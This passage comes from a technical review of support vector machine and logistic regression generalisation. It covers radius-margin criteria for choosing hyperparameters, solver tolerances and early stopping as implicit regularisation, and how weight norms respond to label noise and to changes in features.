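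Chung and colleagues concluded that where a bound reaches its minimum may matter more than how tight it is. The original criterion overestimates the number of mistakes most at the two ends of the range of C, and they call the overestimate at small C "benign". The criterion's success is therefore partly luck, since Vapnik's proof does not guarantee that the bound is loosest where that helps in choosing C.

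### Linear and Gaussian kernels

These experiments all used Gaussian kernels, and the criterion behaves differently for a plain linear classifier. With a linear kernel, the data determine R, and C is the only setting to choose. If the classes overlap, the criterion must rise without limit as C grows.

A classifier with a Gaussian kernel can separate any training set of distinct inputs, however noisy the labels. The slacks therefore vanish as C grows, and the criterion levels off at R²‖ŵ‖², where ŵ is the hard-margin solution, so it may never start to rise. On the splice dataset, minimising the criterion gave the largest C in the search range, about 22,000, though the test error there was still close to the lowest.

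Changing σ alters every inner product, and therefore both factors of the criterion. As σ shrinks to zero, the inputs become almost perpendicular. Glasmachers, in *Degeneracy in Model Selection for SVMs with Radial Gaussian Kernel* (2006), proved that the squared-slack criterion has a local minimum at zero width if and only if the two closest training points have different labels. In noisy data, whether they do is largely chance and gives almost no information about the problem as a whole. A sensible starting width usually keeps gradient descent away from this false minimum.

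The Gaussian results have some bearing on linear classifiers. Keerthi and Lin (2003), in *Asymptotic Behaviors of Support Vector Machines with Gaussian Kernel*, found that after a complete search over C and σ there is no need to try a linear SVM. But a criterion that works across that whole search might still choose C badly when the kernel is linear. Of these experiments, the runs with σ fixed come closest to testing this.

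### Adding other information to the margin

von Luxburg, Bousquet and Schölkopf (2004), in *A Compression Approach to Support Vector Model Selection*, got much worse results from a radius-margin criterion. They used Gaussian kernels on 16 data sets, with training sets of 100 points, and chose C and σ together. Their version was the training error plus √((R/γ)² log n/n), based on the 1999 margin bound.

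They compared it with several alternatives, including some of their own based on data compression. Suppose a sender and a receiver both know the training inputs, and the sender must transmit the labels. The sender can describe the direction of w and then list the points that this direction does not label reliably. If the margin is wide, a rough description of the direction is enough, so the message is shorter. The compression coefficient is the number of bits per label.

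The simplest coefficient assumes that the inputs fill a ball of radius R, and its main term is about 2n log₂(πR/γ) bits. Real inputs usually spread much further in some directions than in others, so most of the ball is empty. A refined coefficient replaces the ball with an ellipsoid whose axes have lengths √λ₁, …, √λₙ, where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. This takes fewer bits for directions with little spread.

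The next table shows how much the test error at the chosen settings exceeded the lowest available, in percentage points, averaged over the 16 data sets.

| Criterion | Mean excess | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|
| Span bound | 3.1 | 20.9 |
| Compression coefficient with ellipsoid | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Training error plus a term in the eigenvalues, no margin | 4.8 | 14.1 |
| Radius-margin, rescaled for the shape of the data | 10.7 | 27.8 |
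| Radius-margin combined with the number of support vectors | 11.2 | 20.2 |
| Radius-margin | 17.4 | 40.5 |

The plain radius-margin criterion had the highest mean, and even a criterion that ignores the margin did better. The ellipsoid coefficient also uses the margin and came close to the span bound, so the margin was still of some use. Information about the spread of the inputs in every direction, which R leaves out, seems to have helped.

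These results are compatible with those for squared slack because the formula is different. On the abalone data set, the radius-margin criterion rose from between about 1 and 2 at C = 1, the smallest value tried, to about 150 at C = 100,000. The training error cannot exceed 1, so it could not offset this rise, and the criterion favoured the smallest C. The radius in this formula has no 1/C term to counteract that preference.

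### A loose bound with a well-placed minimum

In a 1998 tutorial on support vector machines, Burges found that a very loose bound could still be a good guide for choosing the kernel width. The experiment used 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, 10,000 for training and 60,000 for testing. For each width, Burges estimated the VC dimension as (R/γ)² + 1 and used it in a standard VC bound.

The bound was about a hundred times the measured test error, but when Burges plotted it alongside the test error multiplied by 100, the two curves had their minimum in the same place. For the digits 2 to 9, the value of σ² that minimised the bound was always below the best value, but within a factor of two of it. The result for the digit 1 was inconclusive.

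A different bound, the share of training points that are support vectors, was much tighter, but it had no minimum in the range of widths tested, so it didn't help in choosing a width.

Burges cautioned that the calculation was not a valid guarantee, because the margin came from the training data. It also compared only kernel widths on one type of data, so it does not show how well (R/γ)² chooses C.

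### Steinwart's objection

Steinwart, in *Which data-dependent bounds are suitable for SVM's?* (2002), argued that in "almost any interesting case" margin-based bounds cannot explain why support vector machines work. The difficulty is label noise. Let s(x) be the probability of the less likely label at input x. The lowest possible test error, or Bayes error, is then the average of s(x).

The argument is asymptotic and concerns universal kernels, such as the Gaussian, which can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. As n grows, λ must shrink slowly enough that λ²n goes to infinity for linear slack, or λ³n for squared slack. Steinwart proved that, under these conditions and with linear slack, the scores on almost all training points approach +1 or −1 wherever one label is more likely. With squared slack, they approach the probability of the label +1 minus the probability of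 −1.

A squared-slack machine therefore gives small scores to inputs with noisy labels, even when its predictions are the best possible. If 70% of the labels at an input are +1, the score there tends to 0.4. A bound that counts every margin below 0.5 as a mistake then counts every point at that input, although the Bayes error there is only 30%. Steinwart proved that this happens for every choice of λ in a two-point example with a linear kernel. A bound that allows any margin threshold avoids this problem, because with a threshold of 0.3 it counts only the 30% of points with the less likely label.

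Bounds based on the average squared slack have a problem that no threshold cures. That average tends to the mean of 4s(1 − s), which is between two and four times the Bayes error. Steinwart analysed a bound of this kind by Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini, whose main ingredient is

(1 + R²/(λn)) × (average squared slack + λ‖w‖²),

with R as the largest norm. Apart from that change in R, this is the approximate form of the radius-margin criterion, divided by n. In the 100-point example, 4s(1 − s) is 0.36, so the criterion divided by n stays above 0.36 however many points there are. Multiplying by 4 gives a bound of at least 144% on an error of 10%.

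The objection is weaker for linear slack. The share of points with small margins tends towards the Bayes error, unless many inputs have both labels equally likely. The main problem is the size of the bound's remaining term.

This argument does not affect the selection results, because they depend only on where the criterion is lowest. Noise that adds 0.36 at every reasonable λ does not move the minimum. Steinwart's conditions on λ are also far from some settings used in practice. Cross-validation on ijcnn1 chose C = 16, so λ was about 0.000001 and λ²n was below 0.0000001, but the theory requires λ²n to be large. The two-point example requires no such condition, but it has the same test error at almost every λ, so it cannot show that the criterion chooses badly.

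If the bound is vacuous at its minimum, its guarantee cannot justify the regularisation strength chosen on a new data set. The only evidence for the criterion is then its success on a handful of benchmarks.

### Cross-validation took over

The radius-margin criterion remained popular for some years. Guermeur and a co-author called it and its variants the most popular bounds on leave-one-out error because, with squared slack, it worked about as well as the span bound for choosing settings and was much simpler to compute.

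In practice, cross-validation became more common than minimising norm times data radius. *Empirical Evaluation of Resampling Procedures for Optimising SVM Hyperparameters* (Wainer and Cawley, 2017) describes cross-validation and related resampling methods as the usual way to tune SVMs. By then the open question was which resampling method to use, and the paper compares 15 of them on 121 data sets. Cross-validation works with either kind of slack and any kernel. It counts mistakes on points left out of training, so it needs no assumption about how norms relate to error.

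*Empirical comparison of cross-validation and internal metrics for tuning SVM hyperparameters* tested five-fold cross-validation against five criteria computed from the training set alone, including radius-margin and Xi-Alpha. The settings selected by cross-validation had the best accuracy on new data. The distance between the two classes came second and was the fastest to compute.

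## Do gradient-based solvers stop early, and does that hide overfitting?

Cross-validation compares the classifiers a solver returns, which may not be the exact solutions for the requested values of λ. When λ is small, a solver can reach its iteration cap or meet its tolerance while the weight norm is still far below that of the exact solution. Lowering λ further then barely changes the returned classifier. If test error also levels off, an experimenter may conclude that weak regularisation does no harm, even though the solver never reached a weakly regularised solution.

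### A stopping time acts as a limit on the norm

The earlier example with inputs 1 and −1, where each label equals its input, shows the effect on the norm. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the step size shrinks, with time t equal to the number of steps multiplied by the step size. On the logistic loss with no penalty, the single weight w grows at the rate 1/(1 + e^w). Starting from zero, it therefore obeys

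w + e^w = t + 1.

At t = 100, w is about 4.57. The exact regularised solution satisfies λw = 1/(1 + e^w), so 4.57 is the exact solution for a λ of about 0.0022. If the user sets λ = 0.00001, the exact solution is 9.28, but the penalty is so weak that the weight at t = 100 is still about 4.57. The same is true for every smaller λ, so at t = 100 all these settings give about the same classifier as an exact solution with λ = 0.0022.

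The weight grows slowly with training time. Reaching a weight of w takes about e^w time, so each extra unit of norm multiplies the training time by about 2.7. Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the second derivative, is much faster. Without a penalty, each step adds 1 + e^(−w) to the weight, so it needs only about ten steps to get near 9.28.

All positive weights give the same predictions in this example, so stopping early cannot hide any overfitting. It can in the earlier example with one common category and 80 rare ones. There, the exact hinge-loss solutions for λ below about 0.012 fit eight unusual labels, which raises the test error from 8% to 14.4%. Gradient flow on the unpenalised hinge loss passes through three stages:

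- Until t is about 5, the classifier predicts +1 everywhere, and its test error is 28%.
- From then until t is about 86, it labels the common category correctly but has not yet fitted the unusual labels. Its test error is 8%.
- After that it fits every training label, and its test error is 14.4%.

The solver fits the unusual labels last because each is one point in a hundred. The weight on such a point's category moves by only 0.01 per unit of time, while the weight on the common category moves twenty times as fast.

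If the solver stops at t = 50, the weight norm is about 2.7 for every λ of 0.0001 or less, whereas the exact solution has a norm of 5.71. The test error is 8% instead of 14.4%. A plot of test error against λ would be flat at small λ, and the experimenter would miss the part of the path where the norm and the test error rise together.

### Default caps and tolerances

Logistic regression in scikit-learn uses the L-BFGS solver by default, which estimates the curvature of the objective from recent gradients. The default settings limit it to 100 iterations and set the tolerance to 0.0001. In the development version, 1.10, the default solver is "auto", which still selects L-BFGS for a squared-norm penalty, with the same iteration limit and tolerance.

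In scikit-learn's *Source code for sklearn.linear_model._logistic*, L-BFGS minimises the average loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖² and stops when no entry of the gradient exceeds the tolerance in absolute value. It also stops if the relative change in the objective falls to only about 10⁻¹⁴.

LIBLINEAR's rules are different. Debian's *README* for version 2.43 of the library gives C = 1 as the default, along with a separate rule for each type of solver. The default solver trains a support vector machine with squared slack by solving the dual problem, in which the unknowns are the coefficients αᵢ of the training points. Its tolerance is 0.1, and one of the README's own examples lowers this to 0.001 for users who want more accurate solutions. The main logistic regression solver stops when the length of the gradient is at most

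0.01 × (share of points in the smaller class) × (length of the gradient at the start).

When the classes are equal in size, the solver stops once the gradient falls to 0.5% of its initial length. If only 1% of the points are in the smaller class, the gradient must fall to 0.01%.

The table applies these rules to the example with inputs 1 and −1. The last two columns give the smallest weight at which the solver can stop under the default tolerance. In practice, the solver can overshoot this weight slightly because it moves in discrete steps.

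| Requested λ | Exact solution | Gradient flow stopped at t = 100 | scikit-learn, L-BFGS | LIBLINEAR, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.62 |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 4.38 | 5.23 | 4.90 |
| 0.00001 | 9.28 | 4.57 | 8.59 | 5.97 |
| 0.0000001 | 13.51 | 4.57 | 9.20 | 5.99 |

At λ = 0.1, the stopping rules hardly affect the weight norm. At the smallest λ, LIBLINEAR's rule can leave the norm at less than half its exact value, and scikit-learn's can leave it at about two thirds.

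A fixed tolerance fails at small λ because the objective becomes nearly flat around its minimum. Let g be the gradient of the regularised objective at the returned vector w, and let w_λ be the exact solution. The penalty makes the objective curve upwards by at least λ in every direction, so ⟨g, w − w_λ⟩ ≥ λ‖w − w_λ‖². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

‖w − w_λ‖ ≤ ‖g‖/λ.

When the gradient has length 0.0001, the error in the weights is at most 0.001 if λ is 0.1. If λ is 0.00001, the bound on the error is 10, which is larger than the norm of the weights in the example. To keep the same bound, the user has to lower the tolerance in proportion to λ.

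Results also depend on the software version. Before January 2024, scikit-learn's L-BFGS solver used the sum of the losses instead of their average. scikit-learn's *Version 1.4* (2024) release notes warn that switching to the average alters the fitted coefficients even with the same data and settings. For 10,000 points, a gradient entry of 0.0001 in the summed objective corresponds to 0.00000001 in the averaged one, so the same tolerance was nominally 10,000 times stricter before the change. But the solver could run out of iterations or meet another stopping rule before reaching that tolerance, and the release notes describe convergence in the new version as much better.

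You can usually tell when a solver has hit its iteration cap. scikit-learn issues a convergence warning and records the number of iterations in `n_iter_`. In LIBLINEAR 2.42, released in November 2020, Fan and colleagues made most of the dual solvers switch to a Newton method when they reach the cap, though not the solver for the ordinary hinge loss. A solver that meets its tolerance gives no warning, because it counts as converged under its own stopping rule, so the runs in the last two columns of the table would look successful.

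### The same tolerance in three solvers

How strict a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ is depends on the quantity it applies to. Loosli and Canu (2007) investigated this in *Comments on the “Core Vector Machines”*, after failing to reproduce some published results. The core vector machine trains support vector machines quickly by solving the problem on a growing subset of the data. Its developers had reported that it was about as accurate as other solvers. Loosli and Canu compared it with LIBSVM, a standard library, and their own SimpleSVM on a checkerboard problem with a Gaussian kernel, using a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ for all three solvers.

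LIBSVM and SimpleSVM require each margin to reach 1, within the tolerance. The core vector machine rescales the coefficients αᵢ to add to 1, which shrinks every margin, including the required one. The coefficients tend to be larger when C is large, so rescaling shrinks the margins more, and the same tolerance allows a much bigger violation relative to the required margin. For a closely related type of support vector machine, Loosli and Canu calculated that the equivalent tolerance in an ordinary solver is C times as large. With C = 1,000,000, a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ becomes 1, which is as large as the required margin.

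With C = 100,000, the other two solvers reached zero test error, while the core vector machine's test error was unstable. At small C, the core vector machine was the most accurate of the three. Its objective adds 1/C to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, and Loosli and Canu attributed that accuracy to this extra regularisation.

Stopping early therefore raised test error at large C. The checkerboard classes do not overlap, so there are no noisy labels to overfit, and an exact solution with a large C is close to ideal. However, the core vector machine is not simply gradient descent stopped partway. It also checks only 59 randomly chosen points when it looks for the next one to add, and Loosli and Canu had not established how much this contributed to the errors. Their experiment is good evidence that equal tolerances do not guarantee equal accuracy, but weaker evidence about early stopping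 in general.

### Early stopping with noisy labels

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, study a setting in which the training data are separable only because there are so many features. The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, and the label is random: for some true weight vector w*,

probability of label y at input x = 1/(1 + e^(−y⟨w*,x⟩)).

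Even w* makes mistakes, because an input with a small score can have either label. But if the inputs vary in at least as many directions as there are training points, some weight vector fits every training label, including those w* gets wrong. Gradient descent on the logistic loss eventually finds such a vector. The norm of the weights then grows without limit while their direction approaches the one with the widest margin, as Soudry and colleagues showed.

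Wu and colleagues simulated 1,000 training points with 2,000 features. The i-th feature has variance 1/i², and w* has a 1 in its first 100 coordinates and a 0 in the rest. The true scores therefore have a standard deviation of about 1.28, and even the best classifier mislabels about 29% of new points. They ran gradient descent from zero and recorded the logistic loss and the error, on the training data and on the whole distribution. With a suitable stopping time, the test loss and test error came close to their lowest possible values, but both rose again once the classifier began to fit every training label.

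This is a clear case of overfitting that a solver would hide by stopping early. The norm bound is also vacuous here, at least for w*, the best possible classifier. The norm of w* is 10 and a typical input has a norm of about 1.28, so the norm term 2‖w‖R/√n is about 0.81, using the typical norm for R. The ramp loss adds at least 0.29, which brings the bound to at least about 1.10, and an error rate can never exceed 1.

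Wu and colleagues also prove that stopping at the right time works in general. Let w*_k be the true vector with everything removed except the k directions that contribute most to the variance of the score. Training stops as soon as the training loss is no higher than that of w*_k. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess test loss (the test loss minus the lowest possible) is then at most a constant times

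√(max(1, S‖w*_k‖²)·log²(n/δ)/n) + V_k,

where S is the average squared norm of an input and V_k is the variance of the part of the true score that w*_k leaves out.

The first term contains √S·‖w*_k‖/√n, the usual norm product divided by √n, with the root-mean-square norm √S in place of R. The proof uses the same Rademacher complexity, but w*_k is a simplified version of the true classifier, not the trained one. In the simulation, keeping only 10 directions cuts the norm from 10 to 3.2 and leaves out about 5% of the variance of the true score. A smaller k therefore lowers the first term and raises the second. As n grows, k can grow slowly enough for both terms to go to zero, so a classifier stopped at the right time approaches the lowest possible test loss. Its test error also approaches the lowest possible value, because the excess test error is at most √2 times the square root of the excess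 test loss.

To see why the trained norm stays under control, take any fixed vector u. For gradient descent from zero with a small enough step size η, and with L as the average training loss,

‖w_t − u‖²/(2ηt) + L(w_t) ≤ L(u) + ‖u‖²/(2ηt).

As long as the training loss of w_t is no lower than that of u, this gives ‖w_t − u‖ ≤ ‖u‖, so ‖w_t‖ is at most 2‖u‖. With u = w*_k, the norm just before stopping is at most 2‖w*_k‖.

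The stopping rule depends on the training loss of w*_k, so using the theorem requires knowing w*. Wu and colleagues therefore present it as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time, not as a practical algorithm. A practitioner would choose the time with a validation set. When w* has a finite norm, stopping at the training loss of w* itself gives a second bound that can shrink faster. For feature variances of 1/i², as in the simulation, this bound falls as n^(−2/3) instead of n^(−1/2), ignoring logarithmic factors.

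### Polynomially or exponentially many samples

Without early stopping, the weight norm keeps growing, which drives the test loss to infinity but does not necessarily increase the test error. Wu and colleagues therefore prove a separate result about test error, which applies to every weight vector that classifies the whole training set correctly, whatever its norm.

The result concerns problems in which only k directions affect the labels, the noise level stays roughly constant, and the number of directions in which the inputs vary is larger than n by a factor of order log n. The excess test error of every classifier that fits the training labels is then, with high probability, at least a constant times

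1/√(log n · log(1/δ)).

This falls so slowly that halving it requires log n to quadruple, for example from a thousand training points to a trillion. Reaching an excess error of ε therefore takes a number of samples exponential in 1/ε². The upper bound for the stopped classifier implies that about 1/ε⁴ samples are enough if the norm of w* and the size of the inputs stay fixed, so halving the excess error takes about 16 times as much data.

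The theorem compares rates without giving the constants, so it does not show by how many percentage points early stopping would reduce test error with 1,000 training examples. It also does not cover the simulation, because its assumptions require more than 2,000 features for 1,000 examples. The theorem and the simulation are separate pieces of evidence for the same conclusion.

Other researchers have found noisy, high-dimensional problems on which the widest-margin classifier does well even though it fits every label. Wu and colleagues do not dispute those results. In experiments with kernel classifiers on real data, Belkin, Ma and Mandal found only small gains from early stopping.

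### How closely a stopping time matches a penalty

If stopping early is a form of regularisation, it should be possible to say which λ it corresponds to. Wu and colleagues pair the time t with λ = 1/(ηt). Let u be the exact regularised solution for that λ. The inequality for gradient descent becomes

(λ/2)‖w_t − u‖² + L(w_t) ≤ L(u) + (λ/2)‖u‖².

Since u minimises the regularised objective, which curves upwards by at least λ in every direction,

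L(u) + (λ/2)‖u‖² ≤ L(w_t) + (λ/2)‖w_t‖² − (λ/2)‖w_t − u‖².

Adding these inequalities gives ‖w_t − u‖ ≤ ‖w_t‖/√2, so the distance between the stopped vector w_t and the exact solution u is at most about 71% of the length of w_t. The norm of w_t is therefore between 0.585 and 3.415 times that of u, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees.

The result holds at every stopping time and for any smooth convex loss, whether or not the data are separable. In the example with inputs 1 and −1, the rule λ = 1/(ηt) matches stopping at t = 100 with λ = 0.01, for which the exact solution is 3.36. The stopped weight is 4.57, which is 1.36 times as large and well within the limits. An exact solution with the same norm as the stopped weight requires λ = 0.0022, so the rule's λ is too large by a factor of about four or five for matching norms.

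Two classifiers at a 45-degree angle disagree on a quarter of inputs if the inputs are equally likely to point in any direction. So although the theorem supports interpreting a plateau as a sign that the solver has in effect used a larger λ, it does not guarantee that the stopped classifier has the same test error as the exact solution for that λ.

On separable data, both paths turn towards the widest-margin direction, so the angle between them goes to zero. If the support vectors span the same space as all the training inputs, the distance between the paths also goes to zero for a suitable pairing of λ with t, even though both norms grow without limit. Without that condition, the paths can move apart. Wu and colleagues give an example with two training points in which the distance is at least of order log log‖w_t‖, which grows without limit but very slowly.

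### Data without label noise

The title of Shamir (2020), in *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data*, appears to contradict all this. The theorem concerns gradient flow from zero on the exponential loss, with inputs of norm at most 1. Some unit vector must give every possible point, and not only those in the sample, a geometric margin of at least γ. With high probability, the test error at every time t is then at most of order

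1/(γ²t) + 1/(γ²n),

apart from logarithmic factors. Since R is 1, the quantity 1/γ² is the squared ratio (R/γ)² from the margin bounds. The first term falls as training continues and the second is fixed by the sample size. Once t exceeds n, more training neither helps nor harms the guarantee. Shamir proves essentially the same result for gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent, and for the logistic loss.

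The proof uses the norm in a similar way to Wu and colleagues. Suppose that the training loss has fallen to ε. The widest-margin direction, scaled to length log(1/ε)/γ, gives every point a margin of at least log(1/ε) and so has a loss of at most ε. Gradient flow moves closer to any vector whose loss is lower than its own, so its norm is at most twice that length. At most a share p of the points can have a loss above ε/p. All the others have a margin of at least log(p/ε), and dividing by the limit on the norm shows that their geometric margin is at least

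(γ/2)·log(p/ε)/log(1/ε).

The training loss is at most 1/(γ²t). For γ = 0.1 and t = 10,000, this guarantees that at least 90% of the training points have a geometric margin above 0.025, a quarter of the largest possible margin. At t = 1,000,000, the share is at least 99%. McAllester's margin bound uses these margins to give an upper limit on test error.

The classifier's direction approaches the widest-margin limit so slowly that using this convergence to guarantee a positive margin on every point takes time exponential in 1/γ. Shamir fills this gap by showing that the classifier can predict well without being near the limit, as long as it has a quarter of the best margin on most points.

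The two papers are consistent because they make different assumptions. Shamir assumes that the whole distribution is separable with a fixed margin, so there is no label noise and fitting every training label does no harm. Wu and colleagues assume that no classifier can separate the distribution, but that there are enough features to separate any particular training set. They point out that results such as Shamir's cannot show a benefit from early stopping, because those results assume noiseless data.

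The margin γ explains the difference, because R/γ equals the norm product once the classifier is scaled so that its smallest margin is 1. In Shamir's setting, R/γ stays the same as n grows, so (R/γ)²/n goes to zero. With noisy labels, a classifier that fits all the training labels but has a test error of at least 29% would violate the margin bounds if (R/γ)²/n were tiny, so R/γ must grow roughly like √n. The well-stopped classifier, by contrast, has a norm of at most about 2‖w*_k‖. In the noisy setting, a large norm product therefore accompanies overfitting, at least when comparing a well-stopped classifier with the one at the end of training.

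"Never overfit" in Shamir's title means that test error stays within constant and logarithmic factors of K/n, where K is (R/γ)². The theorem therefore allows test error to rise somewhat late in training.

An experimenter rarely knows whether a data set is of Shamir's kind or Wu's. Zero training error does not distinguish them, because both kinds of training set are separable. Signs of label noise, such as near-identical inputs with different labels, make Wu's setting more likely.

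### A test for implicit early stopping

It takes little work to check whether a solver has stopped early. With scikit-learn, the test has four steps:

1. Choose values of λ from 0.1 downwards in factors of ten, and set C = 1/(λn) for each. Standardise the features first, and fit without an intercept, because scikit-learn's Newton and L-BFGS solvers do not penalise it and the inequality in the next step needs a penalty on every weight.
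2. Fit each classifier with the solver "newton-cholesky", a very small tolerance such as 10⁻¹⁰ and a high iteration cap. Compute the gradient g at the result, and check that ‖g‖/λ is below 1% of ‖w‖. By the inequality given earlier, the weights are then within about 1% of the exact solution.
3. Repeat with the solver and settings under suspicion, such as L-BFGS with its defaults.
4. Plot the weight norm, the average training loss and the test error against λ for both sets of classifiers.

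The gradient in the second step is −(1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ/(1 + e^(mᵢ)) + λw, where mᵢ is the margin of point i. Computing it directly avoids relying on a solver's own definition of convergence.

The "newton-cholesky" solver stores a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column per feature. This takes about 0.8 gigabytes with 10,000 features, but would take thousands of gigabytes with a million. The "newton-cg" solver can handle such data because it needs only products of that matrix with vectors. It has had trouble with weak regularisation and nearly identical features. scikit-learn's *Version 1.10* (2026) release notes list fixes for many such failures, but that release is still in development. It is therefore worth checking ‖g‖/λ with either solver.

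If the two norm curves agree, the suspect solver has not stopped early enough to matter. If they differ below some λ, the solver's results there correspond to stronger regularisation than the user requested, and comparing the test error curves shows whether this hid overfitting. In the example with rare categories, test error rises to 14.4% for the exact solution but stays at 8% for the solver stopped at t = 50. In the example with inputs 1 and −1, the norms differ but the test errors are the same.

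A suspect solver's norm curve is sometimes enough to show that it stopped early. With the logistic loss on separable data, the exact norm keeps growing as λ falls, so a plateau means the solver stopped early. But on non-separable data with a finite unregularised solution, and with the hinge loss on separable data, a correct solver should produce a plateau. In the example with one label in ten flipped, gradient flow reaches the limit of 2.20 well before t = 100.

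The scikit-learn documentation example *Analysis of the convergence of penalized logistic regression models* comes close to this test. It raises the iteration cap to 1,000 and records several training scores after every L-BFGS iteration. The data are artificial, with 1,000 points, 100 features and ten classes. One of the fits with C = 100 ran for more than 190 iterations, so the default cap of 100 would have stopped it early. The table gives five-fold cross-validation results for standardised features. The last column shows the fraction by which the model reduces log loss relative to always predicting the class frequencies, so a negative value means the model did worse than that baseline.

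| C | Accuracy on held-out data | Log-loss score on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.6% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 25.9% | −0.29 |
| 100 | 26.0% | −0.49 |

Weakening regularisation from C = 0.01 to C = 1 lowers accuracy by almost four points. From C = 1 to C = 100, accuracy hardly changes, although log loss continues to get worse. The iteration cap does not explain the flat accuracy, because the solver had plenty of iterations. But the example uses the default tolerance and does not report weight norms, so we can't tell how close the C = 100 solutions are to the exact ones.

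Published experiments differ in how openly they deal with convergence. Soudry et al. and Wu et al. deliberately vary the training time, so their stopping times are explicit. scikit-learn's *plot_logistic_path.py*, which computes an ℓ1 regularisation path, sets a low tolerance with the stated aim of making sure each model has converged before its coefficients are collected. If a comparison of norm and test error reports only C and the name of the solver, readers can't tell whether a flat stretch belongs to the true path or the solver stopped in the same place each time. Reporting ‖g‖/λ next to each norm would show which of these happened.

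## Does the quantity track test error when the sample size, the labels or the features change?

The comparisons so far have mostly kept the training data fixed and varied λ or the stopping time. When the data change, the data radius R and the sample size n can change too, so the weight norm ‖w‖, the norm product ‖w‖R and the quantity in the bound, ‖w‖R/√n, can move in different directions. The choice of which one to compare with test error therefore matters, and most experiments report only ‖w‖.

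### Better features and a longer weight vector

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained classifiers without a penalty on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They found the shortest weight vector that reproduces every training label exactly, called the minimum-norm interpolant. If φ(xᵢ) is the feature vector of training input xᵢ, K is the matrix of inner products between these feature vectors, and y is the vector of labels, then the interpolant is w = Σαᵢφ(xᵢ), where α solves Kα = y. Its squared norm is yᵀK⁻¹y.

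They did this once with the raw pixels and once after a Gabor wavelet transform, which picks out strokes by their width and direction.

| Input | Weight norm | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | about 220 | 1.2% |
| Gabor wavelets | about 390 | 0.6% |

The norm rose by 77% while the test error halved. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues concluded that the minimum norm "is not predictive of generalization performance".

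The 2016 equations describe a plain linear model, but a linear function of 784 pixels has only 784 weights and generally cannot match 60,000 labels. The updated version, *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021), states that the pixel result came from a Gaussian kernel. Every input has norm 1 in that kernel's feature space, so the norm product is also about 220.

Neither version gives a data radius or names the kernel used after the wavelet transform. If the kernel was Gaussian again, the norm product also rose to 390 as the error fell. If it was linear, the norm of 390 depends on the scale of the wavelet outputs, and multiplying them all by ten would cut the norm to 39 without changing any prediction. The experiment therefore shows that the norm alone can fail to track test error when features change, but not whether the norm product can. It also compares only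 two classifiers.

The norm tracked test error better when the features were fixed. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues describe two ways to build an interpolant that predicts badly. One centres the Gaussian kernels on random points instead of training points, and the other forces the classifier to fit random labels on the test inputs as well. Both give a norm well above the minimum.

Features also mattered more than the norm penalty on the CIFAR-10 images. A Gaussian kernel on pixels had a test error of 46%. Passing the images through 32,000 random filters first reduced it to 17%, and adding a squared-norm penalty reduced it to 15%.

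### How wrong labels lengthen the weight vector

Changing the labels does not change the inputs or R, so only ‖w‖ can change. For two inputs, let k be the kernel value between them, with k(x,x) = 1. If they have the same label, the minimum-norm interpolant has norm √(2/(1 + k)), which is close to 1 when the inputs are close together. If their labels differ, the norm is √(2/(1 − k)), which is large when the inputs are close together because the score has to change from +1 to −1 over a short distance.

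The size of the increase depends on the kernel. The table compares the Gaussian kernel with the Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ), which has a sharp peak at zero distance, whereas the Gaussian is smooth there.

| Distance between the inputs | Norm with opposite labels, Gaussian | Norm with opposite labels, Laplacian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 20 | 4.6 |
| 0.01σ | 200 | 14 |

The same effect appears with n inputs. Suppose each label flips independently with probability p, and let w₀ be the interpolant for the original labels. The average squared norm of the new interpolant is

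(1 − 2p)²‖w₀‖² + 4p(1 − p)·tr(K⁻¹),

where tr(K⁻¹) is the sum of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues of K. The formula follows from yᵀK⁻¹y, because flipping multiplies the average product of two different labels by (1 − 2p)², while the square of any label is still 1. If some inputs nearly coincide in feature space, K has tiny eigenvalues and tr(K⁻¹) is enormous.

Unlike random flips, clean labels that vary smoothly with the input can avoid those tiny eigenvalues. The factor 4p(1 − p) is 0 without flips, 0.04 at p = 1% and 0.36 at p = 10%. The first 1% of wrong labels can therefore raise the norm greatly, while going from 1% to 10% multiplies it by at most about 3. If 15.9% of the labels are already wrong at random, flipping another 10% raises the factor only from 0.53 to 0.70, and the norm by at most about 15%.

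### Experiments with added label noise

Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, ran this experiment on two artificial and two real data sets. They used Gaussian kernels, so R is 1 and the norm product equals the norm.

In the artificial data sets, only the first of 50 features carries information about the class. Its standard deviation within each class is 1, and its class means are 10 apart in the first data set and 2 apart in the second, where even the best possible classifier has a test error of 15.9%. The real data sets are MNIST, which has few ambiguous labels, and TIMIT, a collection of speech sounds that are much harder to tell apart.

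| Data set | Norm after adding label noise | Test error after adding label noise |
|---|---|---|
| Well-separated classes | more than ten times as large with 1% noise | about 1% with 1% noise, close to the optimum |
| Overlapping classes | little changed | within 5% of the optimum |
| MNIST | much larger with 1% noise | rises roughly in line with the noise |
| TIMIT | slightly larger with 10% noise | rises roughly in line with the noise |

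Consistent with the formula, label noise raises the norm sharply when the original labels are clean and hardly at all when they are already noisy. Belkin and colleagues saw little connection between the norm and the classifier's performance, and they are right about the size of the changes. On the well-separated classes, the norm grew more than tenfold while the classifier made about one extra mistake per hundred. On TIMIT, the error rose by more than that while the norm barely changed. But more noise usually raised both the norm and the test error, so a rank correlation computed within one data set could look excellent.

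Much of the increase in test error comes from wrong labels in the test set, which no classifier can predict. Belkin and colleagues replaced a share of MNIST labels with random digits, one in ten of which is correct by chance. With 15,000 training images and no noise, the Gaussian interpolant had a test error of 2.07%. If its predictions had stayed the same, 10% noise in the test labels would have raised this to 10.9%. The measured error was 12.2%, so fitting the wrong training labels added only about 1.3 percentage points. For the Laplacian kernel, the same calculation gives 0.3 points.

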